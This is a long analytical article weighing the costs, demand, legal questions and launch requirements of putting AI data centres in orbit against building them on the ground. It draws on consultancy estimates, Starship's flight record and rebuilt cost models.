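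The total is $8.64 per GPU-hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Adding 20% more chips as spares and 5% of time lost to radiation raises the orbital figure to $10.91. The ground figure becomes $2.49, so orbit costs 4.4 times as much. Satellite weight explains much of the difference from BCG's estimate. BCG puts launch at $52 million per MW at a similar price per kilogram, which implies satellites of around 33 kg per kilowatt instead of the 20 used here. Even with free launch, orbit would cost 2.3 times as much as the ground before the allowance for spares and radiation, much as in BCG's case.

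Even so, Nishball and colleagues expect a faster improvement than BCG does. In their base case, computing in orbit costs about 30% more than on the ground by the early 2030s and the same by about 2040. They describe this as an upside case, and it assumes that robots in orbit extend satellite lives to ten years from 2032, while BCG doesn't expect routine servicing before 2036. Satellite life accounts for most of this disagreement, because the rebuilt cost ratio would fall from 1.5x to about 1.2x if everything except the chips lasted ten years.

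A second scenario, the "Elon Musk case", reaches near-parity in the early 2030s because ground capacity becomes scarce and expensive. Higher building costs on the ground make orbit more competitive, but only modestly. If a ground facility cost $40 million per MW before chips, instead of $14 million, BCG's cost ratio of 1.5x would fall to about 1.3x.

Bain & Company, another consultancy, finds a much smaller gap today. It estimates that a 100 MW orbital system costs roughly 50% more per kilowatt than a ground facility, assuming that chips cost the same in both and last five years. Bain uses a launch cost of $600 per kilogram, compared with BCG's $1,500 and Turyshev's benchmark of about $3,400, which is based on the public price of a dedicated Falcon 9. Bain's figure may reflect what SpaceX spends on a launch, while the other two are closer to what a customer pays.

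Comparing costs over only the first five years reproduces much of Bain's result. At a launch price of $600 per kilogram and with no failures, one set of satellites costs about $76 million per MW, including chips. A ground data centre costs about $49 million per MW to build and run for the same period, so the satellites cost about 1.6 times as much. But the satellites need replacing after five years, when the building is still usable.

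Bain expects orbit to approach parity by the mid-2030s if launch falls to $50 to $100 per kilogram, solar and cooling systems get lighter and cheaper, and a rack of next-generation chips weighs about half as much as a current one while doing more work. Bain thinks launch costs per unit of computing could fall by up to 80% by 2035, close to the 83% implied by BCG's central scenario. If launch costs fell by Bain's 80% and satellite costs halved, the five-year comparison would reach parity. Over 20 years, the same inputs would give 1.3x even without failures.

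Parrack and Moorhouse spread the cost of the ground building over 20 years and still find parity at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram. At that price, they estimate $35.0 billion per GW for five years in orbit, compared with $37.6 billion for a ground data centre on the grid. At $250 per kilogram, orbit costs $48.2 billion, or 1.3 times as much as the ground data centre.

They are optimistic mainly because they assume cheap solar panels, with arrays like those on Starlink satellites costing $0.75 per watt, or about $1.2 billion for a 1 GW fleet. Gaalema and colleagues put the panels on the newest Starlinks at $10 to $30 per watt. Even $10 would add about $15 billion to the cost of the orbital fleet, making it a third more expensive than the ground equivalent. Neither price comes from SpaceX's accounts, and finding out which is closer to the real cost would settle more of the argument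 than another estimate of launch costs.

### Models that leave out the chips

Turyshev excludes chips from both sides and asks how much an operator could afford to pay for the rest of the satellite. In its simplest form, the condition for matching the ground is

(L + B) × m ≤ C

where L is the launch cost per kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, m is the mass per kilowatt, and C is the cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt. Turyshev takes C as $10,000 to $40,000. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together can then cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations lowers that limit by another $25.

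BCG's satellites weigh half as much, which doubles the limit to between $500 and $2,000 per kilogram. BCG's implied cost today is about $3,200 per kilogram ($1,500 for launch and $1,700 for construction), so the satellites fail the test. With BCG's projected improvements, they would cost about $22,000 per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range for the ground but above Epoch AI's $14,000. The simple test also favours orbit, because it compares one satellite with one building and ignores how much longer the building lasts.

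Leaving out chips makes the premium look larger because it removes a cost that both sides share. *Orbital Computing Can Reach $1 Trillion Addressable Market by 2030* (Burke, 2026), a research note from the technology analysts Futurum, puts the premium at 4.5x without chips. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives the underlying figures as $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. Adding $30 per watt of chips to each side reduces the premium to 2.2x. Comparing Burke's 4.5x directly with BCG's 2.5x to 3x would therefore wrongly suggest that Burke was more pessimistic.

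van Berkel gives no overall premium. He calculates that launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion, a fifteenth of BCG's current figure, using Musk's claim of 10 kg per kilowatt and an expected Starship price of $200 per kilogram. He calls that modest beside the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of a ground data centre, and finds the prospects for inference promising. But he doesn't price the satellites themselves or their replacements, which are most of what the other models disagree about.

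His ground figures also differ from Epoch AI's. He puts computing hardware at $12 billion to $20 billion per GW, well under half the total, while Epoch AI puts it at $30 billion out of $44 billion. His split makes orbit look more attractive because it assigns more of the ground cost to buildings, power and cooling, which a satellite replaces.

### What the optimists assume

Starcloud's Philip Johnston told McKinsey that orbit becomes competitive at launch costs of around $500 per kilogram and cheaper below that. He expects orbital infrastructure to cost less than $5 million per MW, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the US, because a satellite needs no chillers, cooling towers or backup power. Starcloud's planned 200 kW satellite would weigh about three tonnes, or 15 kg per kilowatt.

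Launching that satellite at $500 per kilogram would cost $7.5 million per MW, so the $5 million evidently excludes launch. The satellite and launch together would cost $12.5 million per MW, which is indeed competitive with a new ground facility. But Johnston also expects the satellites to last about five years. Over 20 years, four sets of satellites would cost $50 million per MW, compared with $31 million to $34 million to build and run the ground facility. Chips add $120 million per MW to both totals, so the orbital option would cost about 10% to 13% more, before accounting for any failures.

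On Starcloud's own figures, parity over 20 years requires a launch price of roughly $180 to $230 per kilogram, close to the $200 that Google expects by the mid-2030s if prices keep following their past trend. Harper notes in *The $200/kg Threshold* that people sometimes repeat Google's number as though it proved that orbit would beat the ground, which Google does not claim. At $200 per kilogram and 20 kg per kilowatt, launch costs $800 per kilowatt per year over five years, compared with about $590 for electricity on the ground at Epoch AI's price. Launch at that price roughly cancels the saving on electricity, and the operator still has to pay for the satellite.

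Musk goes further than Starcloud. In an October 2025 statement that van Berkel quotes, he predicted that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing within two to three years. He assumes satellites of 10 kg per kilowatt with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". SpaceX is less definite in its May 2026 stock market filing. In a passage that Nishball and colleagues quote, the company expects orbital computing to improve "token economics", meaning the cost of producing AI output. But in another passage, which van Berkel cites, it says that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year may be impossible to determine.

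SpaceX has a cost advantage that BCG's central figures may understate. BCG notes that separate companies usually build the satellites, launch them and run the computing, and that each adds a profit margin. SpaceX can do all three and pay only its own costs. If the launch price fell from $1,500 per kilogram to Bain's figure of $600, today's premium for computing in space, with equal chip costs, would fall from 3.2x to 2.6x.

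For Musk's claim to hold in the rebuilt comparison, SpaceX would have to build each satellite, without its chips, for about $5.4 million per MW, or $540 per kilogram. This would match the cost on the ground over 20 years, assuming that launch costs $100 per kilogram, satellites weigh 10 kg per kilowatt, only 5% of them fail, and chips cost $30 million per MW everywhere. BCG's figures imply a build cost of $1,700 per kilogram, more than three times as much. Starcloud's target of under $5 million per MW would be low enough, but no company has yet built a computing satellite of this size.

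## Who would pay more to compute in orbit

If computing in orbit still costs about 1.5 times as much as it does on the ground, BCG's forecast depends on customers who will pay the difference. BCG expects them to come from three groups.

| Group | Examples | Size, according to BCG's text | Reason to choose orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency-tolerant inference | Contract review, bulk translation, image and video generation | 40% to 45% of the AI data centre market by 2030 | The user can wait |
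| Sovereign workloads | Government services using health or tax records, backup for critical systems | Not given | The data avoids foreign networks |
| Data produced in space | Earth observation, disaster response, debris tracking | Not given | The data is already in orbit |

BCG calls sovereign work and space data relatively specialised, so most of the forecast has to come from latency-tolerant inference. Customers who can tolerate delay could use orbit, but that tolerance gives them no reason to pay more for it. BCG's June white paper had a different emphasis, saying in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly that sovereignty and geographic distribution were the advantages that would outweigh the premium.

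If latency-tolerant inference supplied the whole forecast and kept its 42.5% share of the market until 2040, about 29% of its revenue would have to come from computing in orbit to reach 12.5% of the market, the midpoint of BCG's forecast. Using BCG's ranges, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. If orbital computing sold for 1.5 times the ground price, 29% of the revenue would correspond to about 22% of the computing.

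### Customers who can wait already get a discount

A job that can wait for a satellite can also wait for the cheapest computer on the ground. AI companies already sell delayed processing, called batch processing, at half price. The table shows the prices per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Pricing* in autumn 2026.

| Model | Fast mode | Standard | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
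| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | $40 | $20 | $10 |

So the customers BCG is counting on pay the lowest prices in the market, a quarter of what customers in a hurry pay.

Suppose a job costs an AI company $1 to run on the ground and $1.50 in orbit. If the batch price is half the standard price, the standard price would have to be $3, three times the ground cost, for the company to break even on running the job in orbit at the batch price. Even then, the company would make 50 cents more by running it on the ground.

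The batch discount probably exists because delayed jobs can use chips that would otherwise sit idle when demand for urgent replies is low. The company has already paid for those chips, so the extra work costs it little more than electricity. If urgent work averages 60% of its peak, the idle time can absorb delayed work equal to 40% of the total, which is about the size of BCG's group. A satellite bought specifically for batch work would have to compete with these idle chips.

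An orbital operator could also run chatbots, which the data links can support, and charge standard prices, but ground data centres can serve the same customers for less.

A business that orders a million translated pages usually has no reason to care where the chips are. AI companies and cloud providers would decide whether to compute in orbit, and they might well pay more if they couldn't get enough capacity on the ground.

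### How scarce is capacity on the ground?

Patrick Bowen, chief executive of the optical chip company Neurophos, says in TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* that SpaceX doesn't need to be cheaper than data centers on the ground, only faster. This is the best argument for demand in orbit, and there is a lot of evidence that power is hard to get.

Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, estimates that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid infrastructure that powers it takes five to fifteen. TechTarget cites an International Energy Agency estimate of four to eight years for a new transmission line. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough power for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them.

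The queues for grid connections overstate demand, because a request costs far less than a data centre and many requests will never lead to one. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had requests from data centres for 293 GW at the end of September, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Its record peak is 33.3 GW. When Texas began sorting large customers by how firm their plans were, Oncor put forward only 45 GW. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, provisionally accepted 24 GW of that as base load, including 10 GW already connected, and set aside the other 21 GW for study. The 45 GW is a better measure of demand than the 293 GW, though it still exceeds Oncor's record peak by about a third.

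The 2,061 GW in the article's title refers to a different queue, the power plants and storage projects across the country waiting to connect to the grid. Developers built only 13% of the projects that joined it between 2000 and 2020.

Equipment and workers are also in short supply. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online as planned. Bowen says lead times for generators are approaching a decade, but TechTarget quotes no manufacturer to support this.

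### Local opposition and the Texas pause

Public objections delay UK data centre planning applications by 490 days, according to figures from the engineering consultancy Hoare Lea reported in Computer Weekly. Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the world's largest data centre hubs, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

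Texas went furthest. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until ERCOT had audited their plans. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Less than a year earlier, he had said he wanted Texas to be an epicentre of AI development.

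The Texas pause on data center permits was milder than it sounded. Campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor ordered a moratorium (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). By 18 November, regulators were reviewing permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT aims to finish its audit in December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The pause shows that a government friendly to the industry can turn against it within a year, but can also relent quickly.

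### How long a wait would justify the premium

A customer who waits for the ground loses the profit it could have made in the meantime. Suppose it could use a satellite for five years or wait for a ground data centre. Over those five years, the satellite makes more money if the extra wait for the ground is longer than

D = 5 × (p − 1) / (r − 1)

where D is in years, p is the orbital cost divided by the ground cost, and r is the revenue from the computing divided by its ground cost. If r is lower than p, the satellite loses money however long the wait.

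| Orbital cost relative to ground | Revenue 1.6 times ground cost | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.7 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 1.5x | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| 2.5x | Loses money | Loses money | 3.8 years |

If BCG is right that computing in orbit would cost 1.5 times as much as on the ground, an AI company that earns twice its computing costs should choose orbit when capacity on the ground would take at least two and a half years longer to get. Many projects now face waits that long, so Bowen's argument is sound in principle, but it fails for today's customers because nobody can deliver the satellites sooner than capacity on the ground.

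The power shortage on the ground may have eased by the time operators can deliver orbital data centers. BCG doesn't expect orbital computing to be feasible at scale until 2031 to 2036. A developer who applies for power today and waits five to eight years will have it between 2031 and 2034. The satellites working in 2040 will launch in 2035 or later, so the forecast depends on new ground projects still facing long delays in the late 2030s. By then, utilities and equipment makers will have had strong incentives to expand for a decade.

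Demand could keep growing faster than the grid, and opposition to data centres may grow as more are built. But a customer who rents satellites as a stopgap can go back to the ground once power is available, so even a long shortage might not create permanent demand for computing in orbit.

### Other ways around the shortage

Developers can generate their own power. On the rebuilt costs, electricity accounts for about $12 million of the $153 million cost per megawatt on the ground over 20 years. Paying three times the grid price would add $24 million, or 16%, while moving to orbit would add 50%. A developer could therefore pay well above the grid price for power from gas turbines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries and still avoid the queue for less than a satellite would cost.

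Governments can still block data centers that generate their own power. According to RGV Business Journal's *Abbott freezes all state permits for data centers* (2026), the Texas permit freeze also stopped projects that would never have connected to the grid. If Bowen is right about the long lead times for generators, they would limit on-site generation too.

Martucci reports that developers are also offering more flexibility. A utility can more easily connect a data centre that cuts its power use when the grid is under strain, because it doesn't have to build as much capacity for the worst hour of the year. The latency-tolerant jobs that BCG expects to move to orbit are ideal for this because they can pause for a few hours without causing problems, so keeping them on the ground would help data centres get connected.

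The same jobs can also run in another country, since customers who can tolerate the delay in sending data to orbit can also tolerate a fibre connection to another continent. For nearly three in ten of these jobs to run in orbit, power would have to be scarce almost everywhere customers are willing to send their data, and opposition in Texas and Virginia alone would not make it so.

Some customers can't send their data abroad, and for them BCG offers a different argument.

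### Which country controls a satellite?

BCG gives sovereign data that "must never cross national borders" as a case where orbit justifies its price. The claim has to be about legal control rather than physical location, because a satellite in a near-polar orbit passes over most of the world's countries.

The basic rules are in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Four of its articles matter here:

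- Article II says that no country can claim sovereignty over any part of outer space.
- Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise them.
- Article VII makes a country liable for damage if it launches a satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.
- Article VIII gives the country that registers a satellite "jurisdiction and control" over it. Launching a satellite doesn't change who owns it.

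If a European government buys a satellite and pays an American company to launch it from Florida, both countries count as launching states. Under the Registration Convention, they agree which of them registers the satellite. If the European country registers it, that country has jurisdiction over it in orbit, so a country can have a sovereign satellite without having its own rockets.

If the same government instead rents computing time on a satellite that SpaceX has registered in the United States, the satellite is under US jurisdiction. Few governments could afford their own fleet, so renting is likely to be more common, and it offers less national control than renting a room in a data centre at home.

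Registration is also only the first layer of applicable rules, according to *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026). Other countries' laws can apply to the same computing, as the table shows.

| Part of the service | Who has a hold on it | Effect on national control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The country of registry | Strong control, if that is the customer's own country |
| Launch | Every launching state | No claim to the data, but the country hosting the launch can refuse it |
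| Ownership and operation | The operator's home country | Can give the company orders, including for data |
| Ground stations | The country each one stands in | Can inspect or shut down the station |
| Relay satellites | Their own countries of registry | Can interrupt the service |

Ownership may be the biggest weakness. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies, even if it is stored abroad. Mondaq's *Navigating the challenges of data center growth* warns that orbit will further complicate how this law interacts with European and Chinese data protection rules. Registering a satellite in Europe would do little to protect its data from American demands if an American company operates it.

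A government could keep control of the ground stations by using only those on its own soil. But that would limit the satellite to work that can wait, such as processing tax returns overnight. Answering citizens' questions would require foreign ground stations or a relay network, and SpaceX owns the largest relay network. Encryption can protect data in transit, but chips normally have to decrypt data to process it.

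### Does orbit satisfy data laws?

Data protection law still applies to computing in orbit. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply wherever a company processes data, for instance if it offers services to people in the EU. Regulators may struggle to enforce it against a company with no presence in the EU. For now, though, operators need ground stations, assets and customers on Earth, which give regulators something to act against.

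It is less clear whether orbit would satisfy a rule that data must stay in a particular place. Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026) says EU countries may require companies to store and process health data only within the EU, with an exception for countries whose privacy protection the EU has approved. Health records are one of BCG's examples of sovereign data. A data center in Lyon meets this requirement, but a satellite registered in France might not, because registration gives France jurisdiction over the satellite without making it French territory.

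Lawyers disagree about how far a satellite's registration determines which laws apply to its data. Giannoni-Crystal says GDPR would arguably apply aboard a satellite registered in an EU country, by analogy with the International Space Station, where each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules. Lupi and de Sá e Frade say that using a satellite registered outside the EU might count as an international data transfer, and that the legal safeguards for such transfers are poorly suited to automated processing in orbit. An opinion article in Bloomberg Law, *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost*, proposes treating a satellite licensed in the US as American soil for data privacy and export control. That would make the law clearer but make American satellites less suitable for other countries' sensitive data.

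Governments may settle these questions before 2040. Until they do, a cautious health ministry has both legal and financial reasons to avoid computing in orbit.

### What sovereignty costs on the ground

Customers can already pay to keep their data in one region. Anthropic charges 10% extra to run its recent models only in the US, and OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional processing on its newer eligible models. Regional processing doesn't give customers full sovereignty, since both companies remain subject to US law. But a government that wants full control can build and guard a data centre on its own land without paying BCG's orbital premium.

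Orbit makes more sense for a few narrower purposes. NSDPI argues that it could provide physically separate computing for national security work. A backup in orbit would survive an earthquake or an invasion. A small, crowded country might have nowhere to put a large data centre, although it could rent space from an ally. In TechTarget's article, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, names secure storage of vital data as one of the two most feasible uses of orbit. But storage needs few AI chips, so it would add little to BCG's total.

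BCG says governments should be prepared to pay more for "structural data security", and some defence ministries probably will. But governments would have to spend $22 billion a year on computing in orbit to account for one percentage point of BCG's implied $2.2 trillion market.

### Data produced in space

Companies that collect data in orbit have the clearest reason to process it there. Weiss and colleagues put typical download speeds for satellites in Sun-synchronous orbits, which include dawn-dusk orbits, at tens to hundreds of megabits per second. A satellite that sends 300 megabits per second for eight minutes of each 97-minute orbit averages about 25 megabits per second over the whole orbit. If its camera recorded continuously at 1 gigabit per second, more than 97% of the data would never reach the ground.

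Processing images in orbit avoids sending most of the data to the ground. A satellite looking for illegal fishing could send a list of ships and their positions, which takes a few kilobytes, instead of every picture of the sea. The results also arrive sooner, which matters after a flood or a wildfire.

An imaging satellite can process some of its data with its own computer. Weiss and colleagues point out that operators then have to install enough computing for the busiest moments, and it sits idle the rest of the time. An orbital data centre could serve many satellites and keep its chips busier. These customers would otherwise have to send their data to the ground over a crowded radio link, so a 50% premium over ground computing may be a bargain.

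The market is small, though. BCG's text gives no size for it, but the amount of computing allows a rough estimate:

1. Suppose 1,000 imaging satellites each record 1 gigabit per second without stopping, about 40 times what the satellite in the example can send home.
2. Suppose the analysis handles 94,000 bits per joule, the figure estimated earlier for analysing uploaded video.
3. The work then needs about 11 MW of computing, or a little over 100 satellites of 100 kW.
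4. At 1.5 times BCG's ground cost, or roughly $20 million per megawatt per year, it would cost about $210 million a year.

That is about 0.01% of BCG's implied market. The analysis would have to use 100 times as much computing to reach 1%. Armed forces might pay far more than cost for early warning of a missile launch, but much of that money would be for the information and the sensors, not the data centre.

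Even on generous assumptions about sovereign work and space data, most of the forecast depends on customers who can wait for results. If space data supplied one percentage point of the 12.5% and sovereign work supplied three, latency-tolerant inference would have to supply the other 8.5. That would require a fifth of all spending on latency-tolerant inference to go to orbit.

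## How many satellites and launches it would take

BCG gives the orbital share of the 2040 market in dollars. Its August article says only that deployment will need "tens of thousands" of satellites, so the amount of hardware the forecast implies has to be calculated.

### From revenue to satellites

The conversion uses BCG's own costs and assumes that operators charge exactly what the computing costs them:

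1. On the ground, 1 GW of AI computing costs $11.5 billion to $15 billion a year, including chips and construction.
2. In orbit it costs 1.5 times as much, or $17 billion to $22.5 billion.
3. Annual revenue of $240 billion to $320 billion therefore pays for 11 to 19 GW.
4. With 100 kW satellites, that means about 110,000 to 190,000 of them working at once.

The midpoints of BCG's ranges give 14 GW, or 140,000 satellites of 100 kW each, which is more than ten times as many as Starlink has. That is more than "tens of thousands", so Elbert and colleagues may have larger satellites in mind (see table).

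| Computing per satellite | Satellites for 11 GW | For 14 GW | For 19 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 110,000 | 140,000 | 190,000 |
| 150 kW | 73,000 | 93,000 | 127,000 |
| 200 kW | 55,000 | 70,000 | 95,000 |
| 1 MW | 11,000 | 14,000 | 19,000 |

Higher prices would also shrink the fleet. If customers paid twice the ground cost, $280 billion would buy 10.6 GW, or 106,000 satellites of 100 kW. The fleet would shrink to 50,000 only if customers paid more than four times the ground cost, which few would do. BCG may also be describing the first large deployments rather than the fleet of 2040.

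Other assumptions make the fleet larger. At Epoch AI's lower ground cost of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the same $280 billion pays for 22 GW. The count also leaves out satellites that only handle communications. Turyshev's example cluster has four of these for every twenty computing satellites. At that ratio, the total would rise from 140,000 satellites to 168,000.

Still, 14 GW is small compared with demand on the ground. Turyshev calculates that meeting the projected growth in US data centre demand between 2023 and 2028 alone, an average of 17 to 46 GW, would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kW each.

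### Replacing a fifth of the fleet every year

If satellites last five years, operators have to replace a fifth of them each year. The table is based on 100 kW satellites and rockets that each carry 100 tonnes. It covers two satellite weights, BCG's current figure of two tonnes and the one tonne it hopes for.

| Needed each year | 11 GW | 14 GW | 19 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 22,000 | 28,000 | 38,000 |
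| Tonnes, at 2 t each | 44,000 | 56,000 | 76,000 |
| Launches, at 2 t each | 440 | 560 | 760 |
| Tonnes, at 1 t each | 22,000 | 28,000 | 38,000 |
| Launches, at 1 t each | 220 | 280 | 380 |

Early failure rates of 10% to 30% would add 5% to 19% to these figures. Satellites that lasted seven years would cut them by 29%. Weight matters most. At Turyshev's 3.4 to 5.9 tonnes per satellite, a 14 GW fleet needs 950 to 1,650 launches a year. Bigger satellites would leave fewer to assemble and steer, but they would reduce launches only if they also weighed less per kilowatt.

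The same rates apply to building the initial fleet. Any satellite working at the end of 2040 will have launched in the previous five years, so the industry has to launch an average of 28,000 satellites a year from 2036 to 2040. If output is still growing during those years, the 2040 total will be much higher than that average.

| Growth in output, 2036 to 2040 | Satellites launched in 2040 | Launches at 2 t each | Launches at 1 t each |
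|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 560 | 280 |
| 50% a year | 54,000 | 1,080 | 540 |
| 100% a year | 72,000 | 1,440 | 720 |

Old satellites also have to come down, and they burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration of 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year. In the simulation, the aluminium oxide from the satellites changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C and affected the springtime ozone hole. Satellites from a 14 GW fleet would eventually re-enter at three to six times that rate, which could lead regulators to limit the fleet's size.

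### Compared with what the industry launches now

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, about 85% of all US orbital launches and almost twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). SpaceX doesn't seem to publish how many satellites it makes, but its launches give a rough idea. It flew 123 Starlink missions that year, according to the newsletter longyield's *SpaceX files for the largest IPO*. Van Berkel says each mission carried 20 to 29 satellites, and that each satellite weighed about 800 kg and had about 100 m² of solar panels.

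| | Starlink launches in 2025 | Needed each year for 14 GW | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 2,500–3,600 | 28,000 | 8 to 11 times |
| Tonnes | 2,000–2,900 | 28,000–56,000 | 10 to 28 times |
| Solar panel area | 0.25–0.36 km² | 11–16 km² | 31 to 64 times |

The panel area assumes 400 m² per satellite at the low end, based on AI1's panels, and Turyshev's 564 m² at the high end.

Tonnage would have to grow 21% to 27% a year to rise from the 2025 level to 28,000 or 56,000 tonnes by 2038, the middle of the period that matters. Growth that fast has a precedent in SpaceX's launch count, which rose 46% a year, from 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025. That growth has since stalled. SpaceX made its 100th launch of 2026 on 18 August, according to Space Daily's *On 18 August, SpaceX logged its 100th launch of 2026* (2026). At that pace, it would make about 159 launches in the year.

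Manufacturing looks harder, because factories would have to finish 77 satellites a day, compared with seven to ten Starlinks a day in 2025. Each would have several times the panel area of a current Starlink and a large liquid radiator. Solar cells needn't limit production if ordinary silicon ones are good enough, because the world already makes hundreds of gigawatts of those a year and the fleet would need about 5 GW. But no comparable industry makes lightweight folding radiators. Elbert and colleagues say manufacturers will have to redesign every subsystem for high-volume production without losing performance, which usually takes several generations of product.

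### What Starship has done so far

Falcon 9 carries about 20 tonnes per launch, so it would have to fly 1,400 to 2,800 times a year, which it can't do. The forecast therefore depends on Starship or a rival rocket of similar size.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 third-generation (V3) Starlink satellites. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to a little over three. Both stages came down in the sea as planned.

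The 15th flight, on 13 November, went better. It released another 26 satellites, and after about 22 and a half hours the launch tower caught the returning upper stage in its mechanical arms for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had planned to catch the booster too but diverted it offshore for safety. It had caught boosters on three earlier flights, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026).

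SpaceX has recovered both stages, but never on the same flight. It has reflown boosters of an older version twice and has not yet reflown an upper stage. Without reusing upper stages, SpaceX would have to build about three every two days to launch 560 times a year.

Starship's payload has also been well short of the 100 tonnes assumed above, which The Space Review and Scientific American (2026) both give as the most the current version should carry. The 26 satellites weighed about 44 tonnes, or 52 tonnes if each has the two-tonne mass that van Berkel uses. Van Berkel's estimate of 50 launches for 10,000 tonnes assumes an even larger payload of 200 tonnes per launch.

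SpaceX may have been cautious on its first orbital flights. But if the payload bay holds at most 26 satellites, replacing 28,000 a year would take almost 1,100 flights, and making each satellite lighter wouldn't help unless it also folded smaller. To carry 100 tonnes of one-tonne satellites, the bay would have to fit 100 of them. Dawn-dusk orbits also reduce the payload, because a rocket heading over the poles gains no speed from the Earth's rotation.

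Starship has flown four times in 2026, in May, July, September and November. A 14 GW fleet needs 280 to 560 flights a year if each carries a full load. SpaceX has two pads in Texas and is working on sites in Florida and Louisiana. With six pads in all, 560 flights a year would mean one from each pad every four days. Musk said in September that Starship was two to three years away from hourly flights, or 8,760 a year. A tenth of that rate would cover the 280 to 560 flights, though a fleet of two-tonne satellites could need more in 2040 if it were still growing fast.

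### The price a customer pays and the cost to SpaceX

The price a customer pays for a launch can be much higher than the rocket owner's cost. Longyield gives Falcon 9's list price as $74 million but says refurbishing a booster between flights costs only about $250,000, and one booster has flown 34 times. SpaceX still has to build a new upper stage for each launch and pay for its pads and staff. If Bain's $600 per kilogram is SpaceX's own cost, a 20-tonne launch costs the company about $12 million, and customers pay roughly six times that.

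BCG doesn't specify whether its $1,500 per kilogram is SpaceX's own cost or the price it charges customers. If it is the cost, SpaceX may already be close to the $500 in BCG's central case. If it is the price, SpaceX would have to pass its savings on to customers, and it has little reason to do so without a strong competitor. At the same sixfold markup, a Starship launch that cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram would cost a company like Starcloud $600.

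A simple model shows what Starship needs to do to get there:

cost per kilogram = (H/n + F + O/N) / m

H is the cost of building both stages, n is how many times they fly, F is the cost of fuel and refurbishment per flight, O is the yearly cost of pads, factories and staff, N is the number of flights a year, and m is the payload. The table uses $100 million for H, $5 million for F and $2 billion for O. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from SpaceX.

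| Flights per vehicle | Flights a year | Cost per flight | Per kg with 100 t | Per kg with 44 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | $185 million | $1,850 | $4,200 |
| 5 | 50 | $65 million | $650 | $1,480 |
| 10 | 100 | $35 million | $350 | $800 |
| 50 | 500 | $11 million | $110 | $250 |

On these assumptions, $500 per kilogram looks achievable if Starship carries full loads and flies 50 to 100 times a year, with each vehicle reused five to ten times. Reaching the $100 that BCG hopes for would take hundreds of flights a year and dozens of reuses. Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that the cost case for orbit depends almost entirely on Starship becoming as reusable as Falcon. Falcon's record is encouraging for Starship's booster, but it is weaker evidence for the upper stage, which, unlike Falcon's boosters, has to survive re-entry from orbital speed.

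Launches get cheap only if a rocket flies hundreds of times a year, and computing satellites are one of the few cargoes large enough to fill that many flights. But operators won't order the satellites until launches are cheap. SpaceX is better placed than anyone to solve this problem because it can first build up Starship's flight rate with its own Starlink satellites.

### Past predictions of launch prices

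Predictions of cheap launches have a poor record, and so do predictions about how soon Starship would fly often.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| NASA, early 1970s: about $10 million per Space Shuttle flight, or nearly $60 million in 2011 money | About $450 million per flight by the time the Shuttle retired in 2011 |
| Musk, 2004: $500 per pound or less is achievable, which is about $1,900 per kilogram in today's money | About $3,400 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 in 2026 |
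| Musk, 2022: a Starship flight will cost under $10 million within two to three years | Starship first reached orbit more than four years later |
| Kathy Lueders, then general manager of SpaceX's Texas launch site, November 2024: up to 25 Starship flights in 2025, and an upper-stage catch within about six months | Five flights in 2025, and the catch came after two years |

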